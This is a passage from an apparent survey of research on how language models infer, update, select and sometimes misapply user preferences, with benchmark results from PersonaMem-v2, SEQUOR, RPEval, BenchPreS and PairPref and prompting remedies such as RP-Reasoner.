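To decide whether a preference was stereotypical, the researchers showed a model only the preference, had it guess what kind of person would hold it, and compared the guess with the actual user. The 16-point difference between preferences that fit a stereotype and those that go against it suggests that models fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions about the user's background.

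A music teacher who grew up in New Orleans might be tired of jazz. Suppose the teacher turned down a jazz brunch, but everything else in the conversation suggests a love of jazz. A model that relies on what music teachers typically like would wrongly recommend places that play jazz. Its recommendations would look well personalized to anyone else, and they would be right for a more typical user.

For other people's preferences, models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they systematically chose the wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for help with a birthday card for a sister who loves jazz, the model may later plan the user's own trip around jazz clubs. The score varied by almost 12 points either way, but it is still far below the 42.1% for the user's own preferences.

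### What this means for prompts that ask for inference

A prompt such as "infer what the user would like" requires an answer even when the conversation contains little evidence. The model can then base its guess on a stereotype or on a remark about somebody else. More reasoning may help it connect real hints, but it can also make a poor guess sound convincing.

As with self-critique, it would be safer to have the model first quote the remark or choice that supports its inference. The prompt could then tell it to do two more things:

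- check that the remark is about the user, and not about a friend or a character in a text they pasted in;
- leave out any preference based only on the user's job, age, nationality or similar facts.

In the New Orleans case, the model should find that the user declined the brunch, and it would have no quotation to support a love of jazz. It might still miss the brunch, but it should be less likely to make up the opposite preference. None of the benchmarks in this section tested such a prompt.

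Letting a model say "I don't know" doesn't always stop it from guessing. Hu and colleagues included questions that the history couldn't answer, with a refusal as the correct option. On those in the explicit half of the benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini chose the refusal 51.6% of the time without any history but only 16.7% with the full history. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 74.9% to 48.4%. The extra text apparently gave the models more material for unsupported claims.

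On the questions in the background-clue half, the history had the opposite effect, raising refusals to 71.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 95.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But the models also missed most of the clues when a question did have an answer, so a prompt that only demands more caution could make them overlook even more of what users reveal indirectly.

### Implied preferences in tool calls

An agent that uses tools has to turn an inferred preference into an action. If a user has repeatedly picked quiet hotels over lively ones, the agent should filter for quiet ones when it searches for a room in New Orleans. It can't hedge with a phrase like "if you prefer somewhere quieter", as a chatbot can in a written answer.

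*Towards Preference Following in Tool Calling Language Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the APOLLO benchmark. In its interaction histories, users state some preferences directly and reveal others by selecting or comparing options. The agent has to identify the relevant preference and respect it when it calls a tool.

GPT-4o got only 51.16% right. This score covers both explicit and implicit preferences, so it doesn't show how much harder the implicit ones were. GPT-4o is also an old model, and today's agents are much better at using tools. The researchers improved results substantially with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions during training.

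Asking the user for confirmation is more useful when the model is acting as an agent than when it is chatting about travel ideas. In a chat, wrongly guessing that the user likes jazz leads to one bad suggestion, but an agent acting on the same guess could buy concert tickets the user doesn't want.

### When an event changes an old preference

Suppose a user says in spring that they don't like jazz, then mentions in autumn having a wonderful weekend at a jazz festival and booking tickets for next year. They never say their taste has changed, but a plan for a trip to New Orleans should now probably include some jazz.

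To get this right, the model has to detect the event, connect it to the earlier preference, and determine which of the two should count. The HorizonBench results showed that this inference is difficult for models even when they are given only the relevant conversations.

*PersonaMem-v2* also includes changing preferences. Models got 35.4% of these right, compared with 40.1% for stable ones. The score for changing preferences varied by more than 10 points either way, so this is weak evidence that they are harder to follow. Some changes are hard even for a person to judge. A user who liked vegetarian recipes and now asks for high-protein meals may have started eating meat, or may want more lentils and tofu. An answer that suggests vegetarian high-protein dishes and asks whether the user now eats meat would cover both possibilities.

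Models have trouble even when the user states a change outright. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models on 1,200 dialogues in which users replaced one preference, such as a favorite kind of music, with another, followed by a question about the current preference. With one outdated preference in the conversation, models answered 88 of 120 questions correctly, but only 25 of 120 when the user later mentioned the old preference again. As the number of outdated preferences rose from one to six, average accuracy over both conditions fell from 47.1% to 31.7%.

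The later mention followed a fixed pattern in which the user would say, for example, that they are "still thinking about" jazz when they compare options. This is ambiguous, since someone who has moved on to folk but still thinks about jazz may be about to change back. Some answers the researchers counted as wrong might therefore be sensible readings of a hint. But the size of the drop shows how much one recent remark can weaken the effect of an earlier, clearer statement.

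Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined the internal representations of eight models during dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, in which users sometimes change a detail. After a change, the models still carried information about both the old and the new value at the places where the user had mentioned them. The researchers intervened on these representations and found that both values influenced what the model did next.

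These were explicit changes of concrete details, and an implied change of taste should be harder still. With the jazz festival, the model would have to infer the change from an event, because no new statement contradicts "I don't like jazz".

An application with memory can reduce conflicts between old and new preferences by replacing the old note instead of adding a second one. If the change is only implied, it would be safer to ask first: "You enjoyed the jazz festival. Should I include jazz in your plans from now on?" A short answer would make the preference explicit.

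## Several preferences at once

The person planning a trip to New Orleans probably has more than one preference. Besides disliking jazz, they may be allergic to shellfish, avoid crowds and want a cheap hotel. A chatbot with memory may also have saved that they go running on Sundays and prefer Python to Java.

Storing several preferences in memory creates four problems. The extra preferences may distract the model from the one that matters for a question. A travel plan may have to satisfy several of them together. Two may conflict, for example if the user avoids crowds but wants to see Mardi Gras. And most of the memory may be irrelevant to a New Orleans trip, so the model has to pick out the few preferences that apply.

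### Extra preferences and the one that counts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether extra preferences distract a model from an earlier one. They put one preference at the start of a conversation, inserted preferences about other topics at even intervals, and ended with a question related to the first. When given a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often as more were added. They suspect that a larger set of preferences acts as a general constraint on the model's answers and increases its attention to each one.

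The added preferences may also bring the conversation back to the user's preferences shortly before the question, as related topics seemed to do in *MMPB*. A late remark such as "I never eat cilantro" could then work as a weak reminder of an earlier preference about jazz.

This is encouraging for users who reveal a lot about themselves, but the test covers only the easiest of the four problems. It used one model that already had a reminder, so it doesn't show whether extra preferences help with plain prompting. The judge also scored only the first preference. The others concerned different topics, so the model never had to combine preferences or choose between them.

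### Preferences that conflict

For a second test, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an opposite for each preference in five topics. They inserted either these opposites or unrelated preferences into a fixed conversation of 100 turns. The model followed the original preference most often when the conversation also contained its opposite, less often when it contained an unrelated preference, and least often when it contained no other preference. The researchers conclude that conflicts don't necessarily make the task harder and may even help a model keep track of changing preferences.

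But the opposite preference always came first and the scored one came later. "I love jazz" followed by "I don't like jazz" reads like a change of mind, and a model that always follows the latest statement answers correctly. The conversation also contains two remarks about jazz instead of one, which makes the topic easier to find. An outdated preference apparently does little harm when a newer statement clearly replaces it. *When Context Changes* found that it can do a lot of harm if the user mentions it again later.

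Many conflicts are between preferences that a user holds at the same time. If someone avoids crowds but wants to see Mardi Gras, following only the preference stated later would give a bad plan. A good answer might suggest a quieter part of the parade route or ask which preference matters more. PrefEval does not test how models handle such conflicts.

The PGMem memory system, by Choi and colleagues, treats the two kinds of conflict differently. If a user who likes coffee says they are trying to cut down on caffeine, the system records a contradiction and keeps both. If the user says they have switched to tea, it records a shift, and it drops the old preference whenever a search finds the new one too. Each remaining preference gets a validity score:

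validity = (*S* + *α*) / (*S* + *C* + 2*α*),

where *S* is the number of retrieved memories that support the preference, *C* is the number that count against it, and *α* is a constant that keeps the score moderate when there is little evidence. With *α* = 1, a preference with two memories for it and one against it scores 3/5, or 0.6. By default, this score makes up half of the final ranking, and relevance to the question makes up the other half.

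Counting how often a user mentions a preference works well for tastes, where repeated remarks usually mean more than a single one. It works less well for needs, because one mention of a shellfish allergy should outweigh any number of remarks about enjoying gumbo.

### The arithmetic of satisfying all of them

A travel plan that respects four preferences but ignores an allergy is a bad one. If a model satisfies each of *k* preferences with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, the chance that it satisfies all of them is *p*ᵏ. At 90% accuracy on each preference, that chance is 59% for five preferences (0.9⁵) and 35% for ten. To satisfy all five in 90% of plans, the model would need about 98% accuracy on each.

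Failures may not be independent, though. Suppose a model follows either all of the user's preferences or none of them. Its failures then happen together, and 90% of its plans satisfy all five preferences. If no two failures occur in the same plan, only 50% do. A model that satisfies each preference 90% of the time could therefore satisfy all five in anywhere from 50% to 90% of its plans, and a benchmark that scores one preference at a time can't show where in that range the model falls.

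### Rules that accumulate

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which the user sets rules for the style or format of every answer. The rules come from real conversations and include a limit of 100 words and a demand that all responses be snarky. A judge model checks each rule separately, and a turn counts as correct only if the answer obeys every rule in force.

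Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns when the user gave one rule at the start. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user introduced three rules one at a time. The 63% figure overstates the effect of adding rules gradually, because the first turn had one rule and the last turn had three.

Comparing the conversations is fairer once all three rules are in force. From that point, models did worse when the rules had arrived separately than when the user gave them all at the start, even though some of the separate rules were much more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or combining them with new ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, still ended below 60% with three rules.

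Replacing a rule was much easier for the models than adding one. When the user swapped an old rule for a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level but then declined faster. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' conflict test, where the newer statement also replaced the older one.

The judge's mistakes add up across rules, as the models' do. In a separate check, the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that obeyed a single rule. If these mistakes were independent, it would reject almost a third of answers that obeyed three. The true scores with three rules may therefore be higher than reported, though this doesn't explain why scores fall during a conversation.

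Style rules are more like a preference for short answers than a dislike of jazz. Still, the results suggest that an application should collect a user's current preferences in one place instead of leaving them scattered through the conversation.

### Apartments that fit but cost too much

Models can satisfy several requirements very reliably when the request states them as numbers. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) invented 150 renters, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, a model picked five of 120 real New York listings. Forty of the listings met all three limits, and the other 80 each broke exactly one.

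Random picks would break a limit 66.6% of the time, but GPT-5.6-luna's picks did so only 1.8% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 did about as well. The models only had to compare numbers in the request with numbers in the listings, with no remark to remember or hint to interpret. If errors were independent, about 9% of answers would still include at least one unsuitable apartment among the five.

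The models were much worse at finding the best of the suitable apartments. For 39.0% of GPT-5.6-luna's picks, the list contained another apartment that was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one. The better apartment was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work.

The 39% figure warrants some caution. A renter who asks for five options also wants second and third choices, which may all be worse than the best apartment on the list. An apartment that is worse on all three criteria can also still be a nicer place to live. When Lo varied the number of listings and the share of unsuitable ones, the figure ranged from 17.6% to 51.1%.

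The extra rent is better evidence, since it stayed between $518 and $564 a month in the same tests. Lo then changed one sentence of the request so that renters said rent mattered most, instead of commute. The typical recommended rent fell by $646, so the model clearly responded to the preference. But the recommended rent was still $606 above the typical rent of the five cheapest suitable apartments.

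More precise wording didn't help. Lo told the model to minimize rent first and use the commute only to break ties within $50, and the result changed by about $3. In another test, the model had to restate each limit and check every pick against it, which also had almost no effect. Removing the unsuitable listings with ordinary code eliminated the violations but only reduced the 39.0% to 34.8%.

The length of the list mattered more. When every listing was suitable, the cheapest one appeared in 93.7% of answers with ten listings, but in only 53.5% with 80. An application that has prices and distances as data should therefore sort and shorten the list before passing it to the model. PrefEval doesn't measure whether an answer includes the best of the suitable options. A hotel in New Orleans can be quiet, jazz-free and within budget, and still be a poor choice if the same list includes a better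 one for half the price.

### Too many preferences in the prompt

Gathering preferences in one place has a drawback when only a few of them apply. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 users with an average of 43 preferences each about how an assistant should help with mathematics and programming. Many of the preferences were conditional, such as "show each step" when solving algebra. Llama 3.1 8B worked with each user over 60 sessions.

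The model completed 54.3% of the tasks without memory and 50.9% with every extracted preference in the prompt. Selecting preferences by their similarity to the question gave 52.0% and caused far more sessions to run out of turns. The best system, which also learned from each user's reactions which preferences to select, reached 55.2%. Hao and colleagues describe "preference overload", in which a model given too many preferences hedges or gives unfocused answers.

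Part of this overload was false information. The small model that extracted preferences from conversations found almost all of the real ones, but only about 38% of what it extracted was correct. The study therefore can't separate the harm done by too many preferences from the harm done by wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B is also small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might handle a long list better.

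### Ignore, support or dominate

RPEval, the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tests the selection itself. A model receives a question with one or more preferences and gives each preference one of three labels:

- **Ignore:** The preference would not improve the answer and might make it worse.
- **Support:** The preference could improve the answer, but general suggestions are welcome too.
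- **Dominate:** The answer has to respect the preference, or it will be wrong for this user.

If a user who is allergic to shellfish, likes spicy food, and prefers Python asks where to eat in New Orleans, the model should give the most weight to the allergy, less to the taste for spicy food, and none to the preference for Python. If the user asks about the weather, the taste for spicy food is irrelevant too.

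To build the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write about 800 everyday questions, then write preferences to match each label. Two people labeled about 1,000 of the resulting cases without seeing the model's labels. When the labelers disagreed with the model, the researchers showed them its reasoning and kept the case only if they changed their minds. This affected few cases, but it favors the model's view on doubtful ones and slightly inflates the human scores by removing the most contested ones.

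The tests with several preferences use two kinds of sets. One kind contains only irrelevant preferences, usually three to eight. The other mixes one to three relevant preferences with irrelevant ones. Per-preference accuracy is the share of individual labels that are correct, and all-correct accuracy is the share of sets in which every label is correct.

People got 93% of the labels and 73% of the sets right. With a reminder to judge whether each preference applies, DeepSeek-V3 got 56% and 6%, and GPT-5 got 39% and 2%. GPT-5's label accuracy was barely better than random guessing among three labels.

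The all-correct scores are low mostly because a single mistake fails the whole set. For people and for both models, these scores are close to what independent mistakes would produce in a set of four or five preferences. Models also don't necessarily judge a preference less accurately when it appears alongside others. All four models in the study recognized irrelevant preferences more often in a set than alone, perhaps because a lone preference looks as if someone included it for a reason.

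All-correct accuracy can also reward a useless strategy. The published averages imply that roughly 40% of the sets contained no relevant preferences. A program that always answered "ignore" would get only those sets right and score about 40%, higher than any of the models. Sets with and without relevant preferences therefore need separate scores.

### Plain, reminder and chain-of-thought prompts

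The table compares three prompts for the labeling task. Each cell shows per-preference accuracy first and all-correct accuracy second.

| Model | Plain prompting | Reminder | Chain-of-thought with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% / 8% | 39% / 6% | 15% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% / 6% | 56% / 6% | 67% / 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% / 3% | 49% / 6% | 59% / 13% |
| GPT-5 | 40% / 3% | 39% / 2% | 47% / 11% |

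This is nearly the reverse of PrefEval, where the reminder brought huge gains and worked examples usually did worse. RPEval's prompt already presents the preferences and asks the model to judge them, so a reminder adds little. Reasoning about each preference in turn helps the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B's drop may be partly due to the output format, since the prompt asks for a string with exactly one letter per preference and a small model can easily produce the wrong number of letters.

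When the preferences were only hinted at in dialogues, GPT-4.1's per-preference accuracy with plain prompting fell from 50% to 22%, while the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 stayed about the same.

The advantage of chain-of-thought disappeared when the models wrote full answers and a judge model checked whether each answer used every preference correctly. With all three prompts, the three larger models got at most 2% of the sets entirely right, and chain-of-thought made the errors more severe in every model. One reason is probably that the chain-of-thought prompt for written answers tells the model to analyze the user's preferences and end with a personalized suggestion, which encourages it to use whatever preferences it finds. But the reminder explicitly allowed the model to ignore unsuitable preferences, and it didn't help either.

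The most common errors were limiting answers to what the user likes and adding irrelevant personal touches. Models rarely left out a preference that mattered. These models are now more than a year old, but the newer ones that Lu and colleagues tested also tended to use preferences where they didn't belong.

### How RP-Reasoner works

The same researchers propose a method called RP-Reasoner, which treats the question as a clue to what the user wants. People usually leave out what they expect the listener to know and mention what they don't. The method asks which intention would best explain why the user phrased the question this way. In symbols,

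*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) × *P*(*i* | *m*),

where *i* is a possible intention, *q* is the question and *m* is the stored preferences. The first factor on the right, the query likelihood, is the chance that a user with that intention would ask this question. The second, the intent prior, is the chance that a user with these preferences would have that intention at all.

A language model can't reliably calculate such probabilities, so RP-Reasoner uses rankings instead. Suppose a user who likes music with strong rhythms asks, "Can you recommend some audio to help me fall asleep?" The method then takes these steps:

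1. It lists the candidate intentions, which are to ignore the taste for strong rhythms, let it support the answer, or let it dominate.
2. For each candidate, the model considers what the user would ideally have typed and how far this is from the actual question. The candidate with the smallest difference ranks first.
3. The model ranks the candidates again by how likely this user would be to have or accept each intention.
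4. It adds the two ranks and chooses the candidate with the lowest sum. If there is a tie, it picks one at random.
5. It writes the answer according to the chosen intention.

The ranking could look like this:

| Candidate | What the user would ideally have typed | Query rank | Prior rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | "Recommend some audio to help me fall asleep." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Support | "Recommend some sleep audio, and include a few tracks with a beat." | 2 | 2 | 4 |
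| Dominate | "Recommend music with a strong rhythm for bedtime." | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The model therefore ignores the preference and suggests rain sounds or slow piano music. If the prior had ranked "support" first and "ignore" second, the ranks for both would have summed to 3, and the method would have had to choose at random. Ranks also don't record how clear a decision was, since a narrow first place counts as much as an obvious one.

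When a user has several preferences, the method decides how each one should affect the answer. If the same user can't sleep when people are talking, that preference should dominate and rule out audiobooks, while the taste for strong rhythms plays no part.

The two rankings tend to err in opposite directions. When used alone, the query ranking makes the model more cautious about applying preferences, and the prior ranking makes it more willing to apply them.

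### What RP-Reasoner gains

On the labeling task, RP-Reasoner raised all-correct accuracy to 31% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 30% for GPT-5. It needs about twice as much computation as chain-of-thought, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-5 reached only 12% with a majority vote over three separate chains of thought, and 9% when it criticized and revised its own answer.

Some of the difference may come from RP-Reasoner's prompts, which define the three labels in more detail than the other prompts do. Under one definition, an answer that ignores a dominant preference is incorrect, which is close to the standard the researchers used to label the data. A fair comparison would also add these definitions to the reminder.

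The results for written answers show more clearly where the method helps. The table gives the share of sets in which the answer handled every preference correctly.

| Model | Nothing applies, plain | Nothing applies, RP-Reasoner | Some apply, plain | Some apply, RP-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 42% | 1% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 42% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 1% | 1% |
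| GPT-5 | 0% | 55% | 1% | 4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from sets where the model should ignore every preference. When the model had to use some preferences and ignore others, which is the usual situation for an assistant with memory, RP-Reasoner was hardly better than plain prompting. With RP-Reasoner, the three larger models did much better on these mixed sets, getting 20% to 29% right, when they only had to label the preferences. Much of the remaining difficulty for these models therefore seems to be writing an answer that carries out several decisions at once. Qwen2.5-7B got only 1% right even when labeling.

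A simpler prompt in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) also has the model decide which stored preferences to use before it writes the answer. The model marks each one "Apply" or "Suppress", then answers using only those marked "Apply". With two labels instead of three, the model doesn't have to judge how strongly a preference should shape the answer, but it also can't give an allergy more weight than a liking for spicy food.

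### Failures from a commercial assistant

The researchers behind RPEval also tried the four methods on cases in which a large commercial assistant had given bad answers.

| Method | Per-preference accuracy | All-correct accuracy | Severity of errors (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 54.8% | 48.2% | 1.90 |
| Reminder | 24.1% | 12.6% | 3.27 |
| Chain-of-thought | 49.7% | 34.2% | 2.22 |
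| RP-Reasoner | 83.4% | 73.4% | 1.07 |

The reminder cut all-correct accuracy from 48% to 13%, although it had made almost no difference on RPEval's own data. The paper doesn't explain why. The reminder may have drawn more attention to the stored preferences without helping the model judge them.

The researchers' choice of cases limits what can be concluded from the figures. Developers of the assistant helped to screen its bad answers, and the sample contains only cases that had already gone wrong. If most of them went wrong because the assistant used too many preferences, the sample will favor methods that make the model more cautious over methods that draw attention to preferences. A sample of cases where the assistant had failed to account for an allergy could easily have favored the reminder.

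The sample also leaves out questions the assistant had answered well, so it can't show how many good answers a new method would spoil. The researchers report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the failures, but plain prompting already handled almost half of the cases correctly. The improvement is about 25 percentage points on a sample of known failures. The effect on ordinary users would depend on how common such failures are and how often the more cautious method ignores a preference the user wanted it to follow.

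## Preferences that do not apply

Suppose a user who likes jokes and emojis in a chatbot's replies asks it to write a letter to a court clerk requesting more time to file a document. The clerk will read the letter, and a joke could hurt the request. The model should retain the preference but not apply it to the letter.

Using a preference counts as appropriate use when the preference fits and as misapplication when it does not. *PersonaMem-v3* also treats an assistant's bringing up the right memory too often or too explicitly as over-personalization.

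Every preference tested in PrefEval and RealPref applies to the question, so they can't show whether a model judges when a preference is relevant or uses preferences out of habit. Testing that judgment also requires cases where the preference doesn't apply, and a separate rate of preference use for each kind of case. A model that uses every stored preference then scores 100% on both appropriate use and misapplication, while a model that ignores all preferences scores 0% on both. The difference between the two rates is zero for both models, and it is large only when a model uses preferences much more often where they apply than where they don't.

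### Jokes for the loan officer

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on formal letters. They combined 10 invented users with 39 writing tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent. Each user's memory has about 152 entries, five of which are preferences. These cover the role the assistant should write from, the format, the tone, markers such as bold type or emojis, and a nickname. On average, fewer than two of the five suit a given letter. For example, bold type may be fine in a letter to the tax agent, but a humorous tone is not.

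Three of the researchers independently labeled which preferences suited which letters, and the benchmark includes only cases where all three agreed. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked whether each letter reflected each preference. It agreed with a human annotator in 89% of 300 cases.

| Model | Appropriate use | Misapplication | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 46.4 |
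| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 26.5 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86.1% | 60.3% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 68.2% | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% | –1.8 |

Models sometimes applied a user's preferences in letters where they didn't suit the recipient. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another letter set out a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Gemini 3 Pro applied preferences almost regardless of the recipient, and Qwen3 235B Thinking used unsuitable preferences slightly more often than suitable ones. Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate, but mainly because it used few preferences at all.

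Yoon and colleagues conclude that models vary in how strongly they apply preferences overall, rather than in how well they select them. This fits Mistral 7B but not the six models at the top of the table, which apply suitable preferences at almost the same rate (86% to 89%) but misapply unsuitable ones at rates from 41% to 86%. GPT-5.2 clearly selects better than Gemini 3 Pro, though it still misapplies two in five unsuitable preferences.

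All ten models could list every preference when asked, so retrieval was not the problem. The models found it particularly hard to leave out nicknames and markers such as emojis, perhaps because these preferences read like simple instructions about wording.

Misapplied preferences don't always make a letter less effective. When Gemini 3 Pro had preferences in memory, a judge's rating of how well its letters achieved their purpose fell from 4.86 to 3.75 out of 5. DeepSeek V3.2's rating stayed at 4.73, although it misapplied 61% of the unsuitable preferences.

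### Reasoning and a two-sentence remedy

Yoon and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE with and without reasoning. In both families, reasoning increased both appropriate use and misapplication of preferences. One reasoning trace shows how this can happen. The model listed a newsletter format, a sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker" as requirements, then checked them off one by one.

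The prompt probably encouraged this. It was based on the template OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory in September 2025, and it included the instruction that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". A model that follows this instruction closely may use everything on the list.

To address this, the researchers added two sentences. The first was "Only include preferences that are appropriate for the given task." The second told the model to suppress any preferences that would violate the task's norms or expectations.

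| Model | Misapplication, before | Misapplication, after | Appropriate use, before | Appropriate use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |

Yoon and colleagues stress that the models still misapply some preferences, but this is a large gain from adding two sentences to the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four models to the best, so its original score is weak evidence of how well it can judge what suits a letter. It apparently didn't apply that judgment until it was prompted to.

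The added sentences also reversed the effect of reasoning in Qwen3 235B. With them, the reasoning version misapplied fewer preferences than the ordinary version and used more of the suitable ones. Reasoning seems to help a model do whatever the prompt emphasizes, whether that is using preferences or choosing which ones to use.

The test is well suited to such a remedy, though, because the norms of formal letters are widely known. The researchers also removed cases on which they disagreed, such as a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, which was too ambiguous to include.

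### One request, two situations

PairPref, by Lu and colleagues, tests whether a model can work out from the situation if a preference about content, rather than style, applies. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences, and the preference and request stay the same within each pair. In one example, the user wants food so hot that it numbs the mouth, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing dinner at a noodle place and isn't sharing the bowl. In the second, the user is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

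The model receives the preference along with 15 other memories. In one version of the test, the model picks one of four replies, which are the same for both situations. One follows the preference, two set it aside, and one is off topic. In the other version, the model writes its own answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether the answer uses the preference and whether it suits the situation.

The first three columns of scores are for picking a reply, and the last two are for written answers.

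| Model | Follows preference where it fits | Follows it where it doesn't | Both situations right | Writing: uses preference in both | Writing: both situations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
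| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Seven of the eight models were reasonably good at picking a reply, but none was good at writing one. Claude Opus 5 was the best at picking and among the weakest at writing. Seeing the options helps with picking, since even without any memories, five models chose the preference-following reply 30% to 40% of the time when it fit and 2% to 3% of the time when it didn't.

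The scores for written answers may be a little too harsh. The judge counts even implicit reliance on a preference as use, without being given the situation. A mild soup with chili oil on the side would suit both people at the table, but could still count as misapplying a preference. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one dish for eating alone and another for company, although a user might be content with that. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on written answers by hand.

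The labels for the situations are more reliable. Two annotators assessed 200 pairs, about half of which the researchers had just revised, and both agreed with the original labels for 180 of them, including all 93 unrevised pairs. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable, choosing exactly the same set in only 62% of situations.

### What "when relevant" leaves open

PairPref already instructed its models to use memories when relevant without forcing them into the answer. Removing the part about relevance changed misapplication by less than three points when the models picked a reply.

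This is less surprising because a preference can be relevant even when it shouldn't be applied. A taste for very hot food is relevant to ordering noodles no matter who shares the bowl. When Lu and colleagues used a classifier to label relevance, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. When asked separately whether the preference should be applied, it output yes in 88% of the situations where the preference fit and 25% of those where it didn't. So "use this only if relevant" can keep a taste in food out of a question about tax, but it gives the model little help in deciding whose taste to follow when a meal is shared.

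A stricter instruction, that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation, reduced misapplication in all eight models when they picked a reply, but it also reduced appropriate use in seven. For Claude Opus 5, misapplication fell by 8 points and appropriate use by 9, so it became more cautious without becoming more selective. Grok 4.6 benefited more, as misapplication fell by 18 points and appropriate use by less than 6.

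Results for written answers were mixed. With the stricter instruction, GPT-6 Astra handled both situations correctly in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. GLM-5.3 improved by 5 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 3, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse. Lu and colleagues have no such results for the other three models.

Conditional wording therefore helped much more with formal letters than with dinner orders. The test for letters started from a prompt with no condition, unlike the one for dinner orders. The letters also involve a familiar rule, while in the noodle example the model must connect a stranger's hiccups with the amount of chili in a shared bowl.

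### Deciding before answering

Models can often judge whether a preference applies but lose this ability when they also have to write the answer. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* shows this with preferences from BenchPreS. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label each one. When it had to write the letter, those same preferences had an average leakage score of 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

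Ministral 3 8B rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but only 19% when it had to label them and then answer in the same response. To find the cause, the researchers measured how strongly models favored "Apply" at the moment of labeling. Telling a model that it would have to write a personalized answer next made it favor "Apply" more strongly, even before it had written a word. Telling it to write "Task completed." next had little such effect. The models could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, so they had become more likely to apply preferences whether suitable or not.

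Letting GPT-OSS-20B reason longer left leakage about the same. Splitting the task into two calls worked better. The model first labels which preferences apply, then receives those labels in a second prompt when it writes. On the letters, this cut Qwen3.5-27B's leakage from 9.5 to 1.8 and slightly improved its use of suitable preferences. On everyday questions, leakage fell only from 8.9 to 4.8 with explicit preferences and from 6.2 to 5.3 with implied ones. The method needs an extra call and can't correct a wrong label.

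Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried a similar idea on questions that need no personalization. They scored models from 0 to 100, where 100 means the answer mentions nothing unnecessary about the user. With a user profile in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80, so a developer can't infer a model's behavior from its family. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems also contribute to the problem, because they retrieve memories even for unrelated questions and models then give those memories too much weight.

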